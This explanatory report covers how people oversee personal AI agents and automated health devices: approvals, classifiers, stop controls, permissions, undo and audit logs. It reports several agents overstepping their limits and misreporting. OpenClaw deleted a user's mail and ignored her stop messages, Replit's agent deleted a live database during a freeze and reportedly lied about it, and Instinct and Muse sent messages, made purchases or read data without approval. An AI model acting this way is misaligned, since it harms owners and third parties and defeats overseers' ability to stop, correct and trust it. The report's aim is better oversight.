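The wording of an approval request should come from the invoice, not from the agent's account of it. The most common error in Zhou and colleagues' first study was a mismatch between the agent's account and what it had done. In one case the agent's log recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed that it had selected 9 July. Someone who only hears the agent's description can't compare the two, as someone at a screen could. Ordinary software should therefore take the recipient, amount and date from the outgoing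 message, and the voice should read those out.

No study here compares all the practical ways to answer an approval request. Lee and colleagues tested speech and nods, but none of the studies tested a tap on a watch or a deferred digest, which is a list of requests that waits until the person has time to read it. The comparison below uses Lee and colleagues' findings where possible and otherwise relies on how each method works.

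| Way of answering | Works well when | Can go wrong because | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken yes or no | Her hands and eyes are busy and nobody else is talking | Other people hear the question, or the device hears a "yes" meant for someone else | Acts she can describe in one sentence and easily correct |
| Nod or shake of the head | She is in company or has her hands full | People nod at each other all the time | Offers of information, such as a translated menu |
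| Tap on a watch or phone | She has a free hand and can glance down | A small screen cuts off the text, and tapping becomes a reflex | Acts whose recipient and amount fit on the screen |
| Deferred digest | Nothing is urgent | An offer expires, or she approves the whole list at once | Acts she can't undo, if they can wait |

The journalist's invoice belongs in the evening digest, since it has already waited for weeks and she can read the whole text then. If an action can't wait and she can't get to a screen, the assistant can read back the details and ask her to repeat one of them, such as the amount, instead of saying "yes". This takes longer, but a stray word can't trigger the action. VisionClaw's wearers adopted a similar rule on their own, going back to their phones for purchases and important emails.

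With any of these methods, the assistant has to treat no answer as a no, unlike watches that act in an emergency unless the wearer cancels in time. An unanswered request also has to expire. A "yes" at six o'clock to a question from noon may approve a price or meeting time that has since changed, so the assistant should recheck the details and ask again if they differ.

### Approval by habit

Asking for approval is useless if people say yes without thinking. The best recent figures on approval rates come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask programmers before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

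That figure is weak evidence on its own, since most of the commands are probably safe to approve. How people respond to dangerous commands is a better test. According to the developer blog Hyrax, testers in a trial by Anthropic stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The fall from 17% to 5% is what people usually mean by approval fatigue, and asking less often should help. But even the fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, which tiredness can't explain. The requests may have been hard to judge, since a command can look routine and still delete the wrong folder, or the testers may already have learned from their own work that such requests are usually fine. If so, cutting the number of requests from 50 to five would leave most of the problem, and the requests themselves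 have to change as well.

Hyrax reports that programmers reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. Programmers also reject plans more often than commands partly because they sometimes just prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to reject a command. Still, programmers who reject that many plans must be reading at least some of them. A plan shows more of what the agent is trying to do than a single command does, and the agent's owner knows more about that than anyone.

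Programmers at a desk have the full text in front of them and know what it means, so they should catch more than someone wearing an assistant who half hears a question in the street. But they also get many more requests than a sensibly limited personal assistant would send, which may make them catch less. The 13.6% figure therefore doesn't predict the result for wearables, but it shows that a stream of approvals can look like oversight and stop very little.

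### When the person needs help with the very thing she must check

Older people whose memory is failing may gain the most from an assistant that listens and reminds. London, Razin and colleagues argue in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* that asking them to oversee it could destroy much of its value. Current assistants already require users to foresee what they will need, plan around it and set the right reminders, which takes the same abilities the assistant is supposed to make up for. Checking the assistant's work can require those abilities too.

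In their example, Ann, a woman in her seventies, visits her doctor, who suspects diabetes. The doctor has been urging her for months to see a dietitian and now mentions finding alternatives to sweets. Ann replies, "If you think it will help, what do I have to lose?" She has agreed to see the dietitian, although neither of them has used the word "dietitian" during the visit. An assistant that summarises only what was said would miss the agreement. It could ask Ann that evening whether she had agreed to anything else, but she needs the assistant to take notes because she can't reliably remember such things.

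She might also say yes to whatever the assistant suggests, and it could store a false memory as one she had approved. A relative could check instead, but London and colleagues point out that some people have nobody to ask, and others feel that such help is intrusive or takes away their independence.

The argument is philosophical and was not tested on users. It also concerns people with mild cognitive impairment, which most older people don't have. Morae's results seem to conflict with the argument, since blind users got more done when the agent paused to ask them. But Morae's users only had to say which drink they preferred, and they were the best source for that. Ann has to recall what happened in a conversation, which is where she needs help.

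An assistant for Ann should therefore ask her what she wants, but check facts in some other way. It could ask while she is still with the doctor: "Shall I note that you'll see a dietitian?" The doctor would hear a mistake and correct it, and Ann would be confirming something said a moment ago. This works only if the doctor has agreed to the device being there. The assistant could also check its notes about appointments against the clinic's letter.

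The same reasoning applies, for shorter periods, to people with good memories. If a driver asks her assistant to handle her messages and it reads each one out for her approval, it gives the job back to her when she is least able to do it.

### Fewer requests, or limits that need no attention

One response to habitual approval is to ask less often, and only when the answer can change what the agent does. For the invoice, the journalist could approve a short plan at the start ("find unpaid work from this year and draft the invoices") and approve each email before it goes out. The agent would read, search and draft without asking. She would answer two requests instead of a dozen, both about things she knows: which work she wants to bill and what the magazine owes her.

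Two approval requests can still fail if she has learned to tap "yes". The fresh testers caught very little, so any action that could do serious harm needs a second barrier that works even when she isn't paying attention.

Coding agents already have two such barriers. One is a sandbox, an isolated space where the agent's dangerous commands can't reach anything important. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability. The other is a classifier, a separate program that checks each command and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the trial Hyrax describes, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and this rate didn't fall over a session. Since August 2026, the classifier has replaced routine approval requests by default for most individual subscribers and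 small teams.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because agents that don't stop to ask can run for longer. It also says that teams using the classifier complete about 25% more pieces of work. The classifier still let through 116 dangerous commands, but it caught more than six times as many as the people did. A favourable choice of examples couldn't explain so large a gap.

A classifier is good at spotting acts that look dangerous to anyone, but worse at spotting an act that is wrong only for a particular person on a particular day. To stop Muse from sending Robb's address too early, a program would have needed information about the sale and his wishes.

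Spending caps and lists of approved recipients limit a personal assistant much as a sandbox would, and the journalist can also keep her home address out of the files it can open. These limits still hold if the assistant misreads a conversation and she approves the result without listening. But they apply to good and bad actions alike, so she has to add a new client to the list before the assistant can send the invoice.

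That upkeep requires her attention again. Sooner or later a limit will get in her way, perhaps while she is out walking, and the assistant will offer to remove it if she says "yes". A careless yes to a wider limit affects every later message, not just one. An assistant should accept that change only on a screen, in a list that includes the worst thing the new limit would allow, and not by voice or a nod. If she needs an exception in the meantime, it can ask her to approve that single act and leave the limit unchanged.

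## Stopping the assistant, undoing its acts and checking its record

Limits and approvals will not stop every bad act. When one gets through, the journalist has to stop her assistant, undo what she can, revoke its access and find out what it did, possibly from a bus with only her phone.

### A stop that reaches the machine

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had OpenClaw working through her email on a Mac mini. According to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, she had first tried it on a dummy inbox and had told it to confirm before acting. Her real inbox was much bigger. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job fills this context window, the agent's software condenses the earlier text and continues from the shorter version. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents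 the keys to her emails* reports that this step, known as context compaction, dropped Yue's instruction, and the agent began deleting her mail.

The blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes screenshots of the chat that Yue posted. The agent listed its commands as it ran them, including one labelled "Nuclear option" to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February that wasn't already on a keep list. At 6 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. She repeatedly tried to stop the agent from her phone, but it continued until she ran to the Mac mini and killed all its processes. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* reports that she called it a "rookie mistake".

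All the published accounts, including the explanation that compaction removed the instruction, come from Yue's own posts. If she is right, her trial run could not have revealed the problem, because a small inbox never fills the context window.

Another weakness of the stop messages was that they went into the same chat the agent took its work from. A typed "stop" halts an agent only if the software delivers it while a command is running and the model then follows it. A dependable stop bypasses the model by ending the program or cutting its connection to the account. Yue had such a stop only at the Mac mini.

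Shutting a laptop does not stop an assistant that runs on a remote server, so the user depends on whatever stop control the provider has built. Muse keeps working after its user closes the app, according to Meta (2026), and dots have their own cloud computers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for an agent that works in a remote browser, advises users to stop a task immediately if something seems suspicious, and users can take over the browser themselves. Instinct, a startup's agent that people text from their phones, also has a private browser, but the reviewer in Hindustan Times' *AI agents are offering to run your life. Should you let them?* found no live view of it and no way to take it over.

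A person who can't see what an assistant is doing may not know there is anything to stop. A New York venture capitalist lost access to the restaurant booking service Resy after Instinct contacted it "hundreds of times every hour of the day" for him, according to Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*. A single check for a free table is harmless, so he could have noticed the problem only by seeing how often the checks were made.

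Personal agents also run tasks on schedules and triggers, so stopping the current task may not cancel future ones. It can also leave a task half done. If the journalist stops her agent after it has cancelled her old dental appointment but before it has booked the new one, she has no appointment. A stop command should therefore cancel future runs, list what the agent did and did not finish, and confirm that the agent has stopped. VisionClaw's wearers often couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had silently failed, and knowing this is more urgent after a stop command.

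If the provider's stop doesn't work, she can revoke the assistant's access at the service it is using, for example in her email account's settings, and its next request to that service will fail. In Ferreira's terms, this ends the assistant's authority but leaves it in operation, which is enough to protect her mail while she looks for another way to shut it down.

### A rule in the chat and a limit outside it

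The rule "confirm before acting" was stated in the conversation, so the model read it as text along with everything else. Models often follow such rules. The Hindustan Times reviewer, for example, asked a dot to cancel some subscriptions but not to click the unsubscribe button itself. The dot loaded the right pages, sent a message when it was ready, and finished the job after the reviewer clicked.

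A rule of this kind can fail even if the agent never decides to break it. Compaction can delete it, the model can give it less weight than a later message, or a web page the agent reads can contain instructions that contradict it. A limit enforced by the operating system or the account works outside the model, so it holds even if the model forgets the rule. If Yue had given OpenClaw a login that could read and label mail but not delete it, the agent couldn't have deleted her mail even if compaction had erased all her instructions. Muse's users can similarly choose whether to let it only read their mail or also send it. Anthropic calls this approach containment, in which its engineers control what the agent is able to do instead of supervising what it does.

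Containment fails when a limit covers the wrong thing. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* gives two examples. Annica Benning's Instinct agent sent her an approval link before any credit card purchase, but it bought a bikini with store credit without her approval because the safeguard covered only cards. Shane Mac, who runs a startup, gave a Grok Bot agent read-only access to his bank accounts and used a second agent for his work chat. His account balances turned up in the company's Slack. Read-only access protected his money but did not stop the agent from passing on what it had read.

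Meta's Sentinel falls between a rule and a fixed limit. It runs on the same cloud machine as Muse but is separated from it at the system level. According to SiliconANGLE, it checks whether an existing policy authorises whatever is being sent out. Since Sentinel is outside Muse's conversation, compacting that conversation can't remove it. But Meta describes Sentinel as an agent too, and if a model makes its judgements, it will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic concedes that any defence based on probabilities lets something through.

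### Apple's limits on Mac agents

Operating systems are a natural place for limits because every program has to go through them. On a Mac, the broadest permission is Full Disk Access, which Apple created for software such as backup programs. It opens all files, including mail, messages and browsing history. No app can grant it to itself, so the user has to do it in the system settings (Shivam, 2026, *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*). An AI agent with this permission can interpret the files and act on what it finds, whereas a backup program only copies them. According to *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps* (Lung, 2026), OpenAI's Mac app can read and send a user's texts only if she turns on Full Disk Access, so to delegate her texts she must also give it access to all her other files.

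In September a columnist for *Inc.*, Jason Aten, reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without permission. Meta replied that users must turn on both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector, and the Los Angeles Times reported both accounts. Days later Apple announced new controls, and released them on 16 November in a test version of macOS 27.3.

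Before the update, a single setting let an app send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control other apps. Now assistive technology has its own setting, and apps that automate other apps need a "System & App Protection Override". Under the override, a user can let an agent work with Mail but not Messages, according to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*, and can make it ask each time. Full Disk Access remains, with a blunter warning. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* quotes the warning that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app. The screen then lists the powers the user is granting, such as reading, changing, deleting and exporting all of that data. Robb saw no list of this kind when he chose "Allow Always" for his keyboard sale.

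The largest gap is that permissions people have already granted stay valid, as Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) points out. An agent given full access in October keeps it unless the user changes the settings. The new menu-bar indicator, which appears whenever one app controls another through the override, may also fail to alert users to an agent if a harmless tool keeps it on all day. Early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss it, and one said it was on for window-management tools they had approved long ago.

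These controls also work only on the Mac. If the journalist has connected her mail account directly to Muse's cloud computer, nothing on her laptop can block that connection. The default may be different on a phone. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had never connected. A colleague found that Muse had access to notifications on Android phones by default. Signal encrypts a message on its way to the phone, but the notification shows the text after it arrives. Meta says that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Reuters, working with Signal and the research institute AI Now, reproduced the access.

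### Delaying what she can't undo, and reversing the rest

A sent email can't be recalled, so it has to be stopped before it goes out. In August 2026 Katie Jacobs Stanton reported that Instinct had sent an email for her without authorisation, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI. She disconnected her email, and the company later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. If her mail account had held every message from the agent for an hour, she could have caught this one even though the agent had skipped the approval. The account has to enforce the delay, as it does any other limit, because the agent could wrongly decide not to wait.

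The less often the owner checks her phone, the longer the delay needs to be. Suppose the journalist checks every g minutes, and the assistant announces at a random moment that it will send an email in d minutes. If d is shorter than g, the chance that she looks in time is d/g. If she checks once an hour, a five-minute delay gives her a chance of 5/60, or about 8%, and a 54-minute delay gives her 90%. She also has to notice that something is wrong. While she sleeps, the gap is eight hours and a one-hour delay does little, so messages that the assistant queues at night should wait until she has opened the list in the morning. Most personal email can wait that long, but when a reply can't, such as one to a landlord who wants an answer by noon, the assistant has to reach her and ask.

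If an agent's act can be undone, the agent must not be able to block the undo. The command in Yue's screenshot was for trashing mail, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so the owner has time to restore them unless the agent can also empty the trash. Backups need the same protection. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted investor Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze on changes. Storyboard18's *Replit CEO apologises after AI tool deletes company data, fakes 4,000 profiles* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive pointed to backups from which users could restore a whole project in one click. He also promised to separate development databases from live ones, another limit that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

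Many everyday acts are only partly reversible. Benning could not cancel the bikini order and hoped the shop would accept a return. When the agent booked a dinner on a night it had reason to know she was busy, she had to have it ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head. The restaurant agreed, but it could have refused. A return guarantee like the one covering some of Muse's purchases reduces the loss, but the buyer still has to send the item back. The time to undo an act is also limited, whether by the shop's return period or the 30 days that deleted items stay in the trash, so an owner who reads her assistant's log once a month will find mistakes she can no longer undo.

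### Withdrawing access and deleting memory

After Claire Vo disconnected Instinct from her Google account, the agent still produced a summary of her email. According to the AI Incident Database, Instinct had kept copies of her messages so that it could search them later. The last stored email reportedly dated from before she disconnected the account, so doing so probably cut off Instinct's access as designed.

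Revoking access cancels the credential that lets an assistant request data, so later requests fail, but the provider's servers have already received the data from earlier ones. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that an agent given a credit card account takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. By the time the journalist changes her mind, the contents of her inbox may be in copied messages, the agent's notes about her, old conversations and anything it has sent to others. The provider may also have used her emails for training. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* describes terms that give Instinct a broad, perpetual licence to train on users' material.

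Each of these copies has to be deleted separately, and button labels can mislead. According to OpenAI, "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT makes the model less likely to bring a fact up but doesn't delete the source. "Delete and turn off memory" removes the remembered summary but not past chats. Turning off memory sharing between ChatGPT and a user's dots doesn't automatically delete what the dots have received. Conclusions can also remain after the data behind them is deleted. OpenAI says that with its Atlas browser, it deletes the contents of a web page as soon as it has summarised them, and the summary within seven days. Before then, it uses the summary to update the "memories" that the user can view and control, which have no such deadline.

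The journalist should, in this order, stop the agent, revoke its access at each service, save a copy of the log, and delete the memory, chats and stored files. If she wipes the agent's memory while it still has access, it can read the inbox again and rebuild what she deleted. Deleting the conversations before she saves the log may destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Some weeks later, she can request a copy of her data to check whether the deletion worked.

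Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, pointed out to the Associated Press that an agent reading someone's texts is also reading what friends and family wrote. Those friends and relatives can't stop the agent, undo its acts or check its record, because they have no account with the provider and no access to the controls.

### A record the assistant did not write

An assistant will usually give a fluent answer when asked about an accident, which is the easiest way to investigate one, but the language model writes that answer from whatever is in its context window. Unless the software gives it a log, it doesn't look anything up, and after a compaction the window may no longer contain the event.

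When Mac demanded to know how his bank balances had reached Slack, the bot answered that it had picked the wrong audience. Mac later concluded that it had confused chat groups with similar names, so the answer may have been roughly right. Lemkin, by contrast, says that Replit's agent hid the deletion and lied about it. The agent later said it had panicked. In Aten's case, TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* also accuses Muse of lying about what it was doing, though Meta disputes that the access was unauthorised. The tone of these answers does not show which are accurate.

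Reuters reported that a Meta employee's Muse assistant added two bank balances, one from Capital One and one from Charles Schwab, to its usual messages about fishing weather. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that he was seeing someone else's balances. A Meta spokesperson said that many apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, meaning that the model had made the information up, but Reuters could not establish whether that had happened here. Invented balances would make the message merely odd, while real ones would mean that Meta had exposed a stranger's finances. The message would look the same either way, so only a record of the data the software had loaded before Muse wrote it could settle the question.

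Such a record has to come from the systems around the model, such as the server that passed on each request, the mail account that sent the message or the payment firm that charged the card. For each act, it should show the time, the exact content sent, the permission that allowed it and the data the agent had just read. Muse offers its users an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do, but Meta did not specify in its announcement which part of the system writes it. If Sentinel or the virtual machine compiles the trail from actual traffic, it is strong evidence. If Muse writes it, it is only Muse's own account of its actions.

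In several of these cases, people found out what the assistant had done from outside sources. Benning learned about the bikini from the shop's confirmation email, and Mac heard from an employee who had seen the Slack message. An owner can use such sources to check the assistant's log by picking ten items from her sent folder, bank statement and calendar and looking for each in the log. The check should start from the outside sources because one that starts from the log can find false entries but not acts the log left out.

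### What the companies offer

The table covers the controls that four large companies described in 2026. A dash marks something to ask the company about before relying on it.

| Product | Stopping it | Seeing what it did | How long a permission lasts | Deleting what it knows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Mac controls in macOS 27.3 (test version) | Switch off an app's access in the system settings | An indicator while one app controls another; no history | Until revoked, or for one use if the user chooses "ask each time" | Outside Apple's control once an app has read it | Help Net Security, Shivam |
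| Google, Personal Intelligence | — | — | Starts when the user opts in | — | Futurism |
| Meta, Muse | Disconnect any service at any time | Live view of the browser; audit trail of past and planned acts | Until the user changes or withdraws it, if granted as "always allow" | Tell it to "forget" something; delete message history | Meta, Axios, Los Angeles Times |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Stop the task or take over the browser | Live view of the browser | OpenAI advises regular reviews | Clear the remote browser's data; delete memory and chats separately | OpenAI, OpenAI |

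The rows cover different kinds of product. Apple's entries describe limits on other companies' agents. Its own assistant, Siri AI, can act in apps such as Messages and Reminders, but the Siri app that gathers the user's conversations with it is a chat history, not a log of acts. Google's feature mainly reads data, so deletion matters more for it than a stop button. Futurism's *The Amount Google’s AI Knows About You* reports that the feature can search a subscriber's Gmail and Photos once she opts in, and that a more powerful version also covers her Search and YouTube history.

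Meta has the fullest set of controls on paper, but one of its plans would change who can use the record. In September it said that later in the year it would introduce a version of Muse's cloud computer that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. That would be good for privacy, but it would make mistakes harder for Meta to investigate. Meta contacted Robb after his keyboard sale to talk through what had gone wrong. With the new version, it couldn't open a user's conversations with Muse to look into such a case, so the log would have to be complete and clear enough for the user to understand without an engineer's help.

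## What watches and insulin pumps that act on their own have shown

The personal agents described so far have been on sale for only months, so no one yet knows how often they go wrong. Watches that phone for an ambulance and pumps that dose insulin have been in use for years, and people have counted some of their mistakes. Each of these devices looks for one thing, using a fixed rule or a small trained model, so their error rates can't be used to estimate those of an agent that reads email. The way they divide work between the device and the person may still apply to such an agent.

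### How a watch decides to call for help

A veto window is a good fit for someone who may be unconscious. On an Apple Watch, Apple describes the sequence after a hard fall like this:

1. The watch detects the fall, taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and shows an alert. She can call for help or dismiss it.
2. If she is moving, the watch waits for her answer and never calls by itself.
3. If she has not moved for about a minute, a 30-second countdown begins. The taps continue and the sound gets louder, so that someone nearby may hear it too.
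4. If nobody taps "Cancel", the watch calls the emergency services, plays a recorded message and gives her location. It also alerts the emergency contacts she has chosen.

If an Apple Watch calls emergency services by mistake, Apple asks the wearer to stay on the line and explain, because a dispatcher who hears only a hang-up can't tell what happened.

Two similar features use different settings. Crash Detection on iPhones and Apple Watches responds to severe car crashes. Loss of Pulse Detection on Google's Pixel Watch 3 responds when the wearer's pulse seems to have stopped.

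| Feature | Time to cancel | What stops the call | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall Detection (Apple) | About a minute without movement, then 30 seconds | A tap, or moving | Adults only; on automatically for those who gave an age of 55 or over |
| Crash Detection (Apple) | A 10-second alert, then 30 seconds | A tap | On by default on supported devices |
| Loss of Pulse Detection (Google) | 35 seconds, over two check-ins | A tap, or a deliberate arm movement | Not intended for people with existing heart conditions |

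Google has published the most about how its detector works. According to *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025), the watch first checks for a sudden drop in the pulse signal while the arm is still. A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped, and extra light sensors check for a weak pulse. Cardiac arrests are too rare to wait for, so the researchers recorded patients whose hearts doctors had briefly stopped to test an implanted defibrillator. Cutting off blood to the arm with a tourniquet produced much the same signal, so they could collect training data more safely. Apple's support pages don't explain its methods, though the company has said it trained Crash Detection on records of real driving and crashes.

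### Why silence can count as a yes

In one of Google's studies, the check-in appeared 16 times, and responsive wearers cleared it 15 times, so they failed to answer about one time in 16. Since an unconscious wearer never answers, these figures imply that silence multiplies the odds of a real emergency by about 16. The sample is tiny, but this reasoning explains why the watch may treat no answer as permission to act.

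An email is different. If the journalist's agent announces that it will send an invoice in five minutes, she is about equally likely to miss the announcement whether or not she objects. Her silence multiplies the odds by about one, so the agent learns almost nothing from it.

Waiting also has a downside in an emergency. Shah and Sunshine write that each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by 7–10%, so a 35-second wait lowers it by roughly 4–6%. They compare this with a much larger gap around Seattle, where 20% of people survive a cardiac arrest that someone witnesses and 4% survive one that nobody sees. Part of that gap may come from differences between the two groups of patients, but a call after 35 seconds is clearly better than none.

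### Who pays for a false call

Google's watch made one unintentional call in 21.67 user-years, according to *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*. At that rate, a million wearers would produce about 46,000 such calls a year. The estimate rests on a single event, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,000 to 250,000. The detector caught only 67% of the pulse losses that researchers simulated with a tourniquet. A more sensitive setting would catch more but also make more false calls.

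Apple's Crash Detection made many false emergency calls once it was in public use. According to the University of Cincinnati's *WCPO* (2022), which summarises a report by the local television station of that name, one Ohio dispatch centre received 12 calls in three weeks from iPhones whose owners were riding a roller coaster. During the ski season that followed, Pitkin County reported 15 to 20 automated calls a day from its four ski areas, according to KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023). None was a real emergency on the slopes, according to iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing*. In Fox Business's *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*, a Minnesota sheriff said that one ski county had received 155 false calls since the start of December.

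The skiers had time to cancel the alerts but missed the chance. A phone inside a jacket is easy to miss on a windy slope, so a skier's failure to respond was weak evidence of injury. Summit County's two call-takers still had to look into every alert. In The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*, the call centre's director says that owners often didn't answer when a dispatcher called back, and ski patrol then had to go and look.

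These calls did almost no harm to the skiers, but they burdened dispatchers and delayed anyone waiting behind them. Horvitz's rule also leaves out harm to people other than the user. Apple told Pitkin County that a fix was coming in early 2023. It has also lengthened the wait after the first alert, from 10 seconds in an earlier version of its instructions to 30 in the current one. The longer wait helps skiers who are slow to reach their phones, but not those who can't hear the alert.

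It is harder to establish how many real falls the watches catch. Apple says only that its watch can't detect all of them and may mistake high-impact activity for a fall. Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research in *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* and found that detectors developed on simulated falls did poorly on real ones. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes the usual test, in which young adults drop onto padded mattresses. One system tested in the laboratory caught every fall and ignored 92.5% of everyday movements, but it raised a false alarm for about one movement in 13, which is too many for daily use.

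*Development and Validation of a Fall Detection System for Older Adults* (Rice, Peeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that current detectors don't reliably recognise falls from wheelchairs. It also reports that people who fall from a wheelchair spend an average of nine minutes on the floor, and 80% need help getting up. The absence of an alert from a watch therefore doesn't mean that a relative in a wheelchair hasn't fallen.

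### Notices that leave the decision open

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and often causes no symptoms. Watches can detect signs of it from the pulse, but they only notify the wearer. Under the published version of Apple's rule, the watch samples the pulse for one minute every two hours, according to *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025). If a sample looks irregular, the watch samples every 15 minutes, and if five out of six samples are irregular, it sends a notice. Apple has not published details of later versions.

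The Apple Heart Study, which Apple paid for, tested whether a smartwatch could identify atrial fibrillation. Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, recruited 419,297 people who said they didn't have the condition. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 (0.52%) received a notice. The study then offered each a video consultation and mailed out a patch that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical trace doctors use for diagnosis, for up to a week.

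Of the 450 people who returned usable patches, 34% had atrial fibrillation. Some of the other 66% may have had it when the watch notified them, because the rhythm comes and goes and people put the patch on an average of 13 days after the notice. Comparing the two devices at the same moment is a fairer check. When the watch sent another notice while someone was wearing the patch, the patch showed atrial fibrillation 84% of the time.

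The weak point was follow-up after the notice. MedTech Dive reports that 1,216 of the 2,161 people notified never began the first consultation. Most new diagnoses in the final survey came from people who had received no notice. By MedTech Dive's figures, 3,070 of these 293,015 people reported a new diagnosis, compared with 404 of the 929 notified people. These are self-reports, and some people may have become ill while not wearing the watch.

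In a later study, *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF*, Wasserlauf, Vogel and colleagues (2023) measured what the watch missed by giving it to 30 patients who already had implanted heart monitors. The watch notified eight of the 11 people who had atrial fibrillation while wearing it, and nobody who hadn't. It caught 21 of 35 episodes. Another five patients had episodes only while they weren't wearing the watch.

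### How many notices are false

The same detector can be mostly right in one group of people and mostly wrong in another. Suppose that a fraction q of wearers have the condition, that the watch detects a fraction s of them, and that it wrongly notifies a fraction f of everyone else. The share of notices that are false is then:

(1 − q)f / [qs + (1 − q)f]

Take s as 72%, from Wasserlauf and colleagues' eight in 11. Their study is too small to give f, so assume 0.2%, which is below the 0.52% of people who received any notice in the Apple Heart Study. For 100,000 wearers:

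| Wearers with the condition | Correct notices | False notices | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (mostly young people) | 72 | 200 | 74% |
| 1% | 720 | 198 | 22% |
| 5% (older people at higher risk) | 3,600 | 190 | 5% |

The number of false notices barely changes from row to row, but the number of correct ones varies. This is a good reason to aim such a feature at older people, and the same pattern applies to an assistant that looks for something rare, such as fraud in its owner's bank statements.

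Frequent checking increases the number of people who get false alerts. Kakei, Senoo and colleagues (2026), in *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts*, followed 3,820 Japanese people aged 60 or over who used a home blood pressure monitor, not a wearable, that also takes an ECG. In three months 1,700 people received at least one alert, and cardiologists confirmed atrial fibrillation in only 220 of them. About 41% of the people without the condition had a false alert. If everyone made four recordings a day, as instructed, and the errors were independent, an error rate of about one in 680 recordings would be enough to produce that result. An always-on assistant makes many more than four judgements a day.

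Only 23.5% of those alerted saw a doctor about the alert within three months. This was partly sensible because most of the alerts were wrong. But Kakei and colleagues also found that 105 of the 220 people with the condition still had no diagnosis after a year. Their alerts included advice to consult a doctor, but nobody followed up with them.

### What the clinician adds

There are good medical reasons for a watch to only send a notice. The usual treatment is a blood-thinning drug, which can cause bleeding, and Johnson and colleagues point out that many of the younger people a watch flags have too low a stroke risk to benefit. There is also time to check, unlike after a car crash. The package insert quoted in the *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* says that neither users nor medical professionals may diagnose or treat on the app's judgement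 alone.

That instruction works only if the professional judges independently. Avidan, Weizman and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Physicians’ Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation*, asked 196 doctors in Israel to read 40 Apple Watch ECGs, each shown with the watch's own label. Half the labels were wrong. The odds that a doctor would misread the trace were 32 times higher when the watch had missed atrial fibrillation. Neither years of experience nor confidence protected doctors from this error, though regular practice with such traces did. The researchers chose the traces, and far fewer than half of the labels would be wrong in a clinic, so doctors there have more reason to trust them. Still, seeing the machine's answer first makes a second reader a much weaker check.

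The EQUAL trial in the Netherlands shows a working arrangement for human oversight. It gave watches to 219 people aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke and compared them with 218 who had ordinary care. Wearers recorded an ECG themselves when the watch sent a notice or they felt symptoms. According to TCTMD's *Smartwatch Increases AF Diagnosis in Older, High-risk Patients*, two trained nurses reviewed each recording within 24 hours and took suspicious ones to a cardiologist, and the treating cardiologist decided on treatment. Of 37 people with a recording first labelled atrial fibrillation, 20 turned out to have it.

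*Enhanced Detection and Prompt Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation Using Apple Watch* (2026) reports that after six months, doctors had found atrial fibrillation in 9.6% of the watch group and 2.3% of the others. The trial was too small to show whether finding more cases prevented strokes. It also relied on staff whom most watch owners don't have. Johnson and colleagues estimate that giving a week-long ECG to everyone who gets a notice would produce 31 million days of recordings worldwide and take capacity from patients who need it more.

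### Insulin pumps, where nobody approves each dose

An automated insulin pump acts most independently, making changes hundreds of times a day without the wearer's approval. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin harms them within hours and over years, and too much can make them pass out within an hour.

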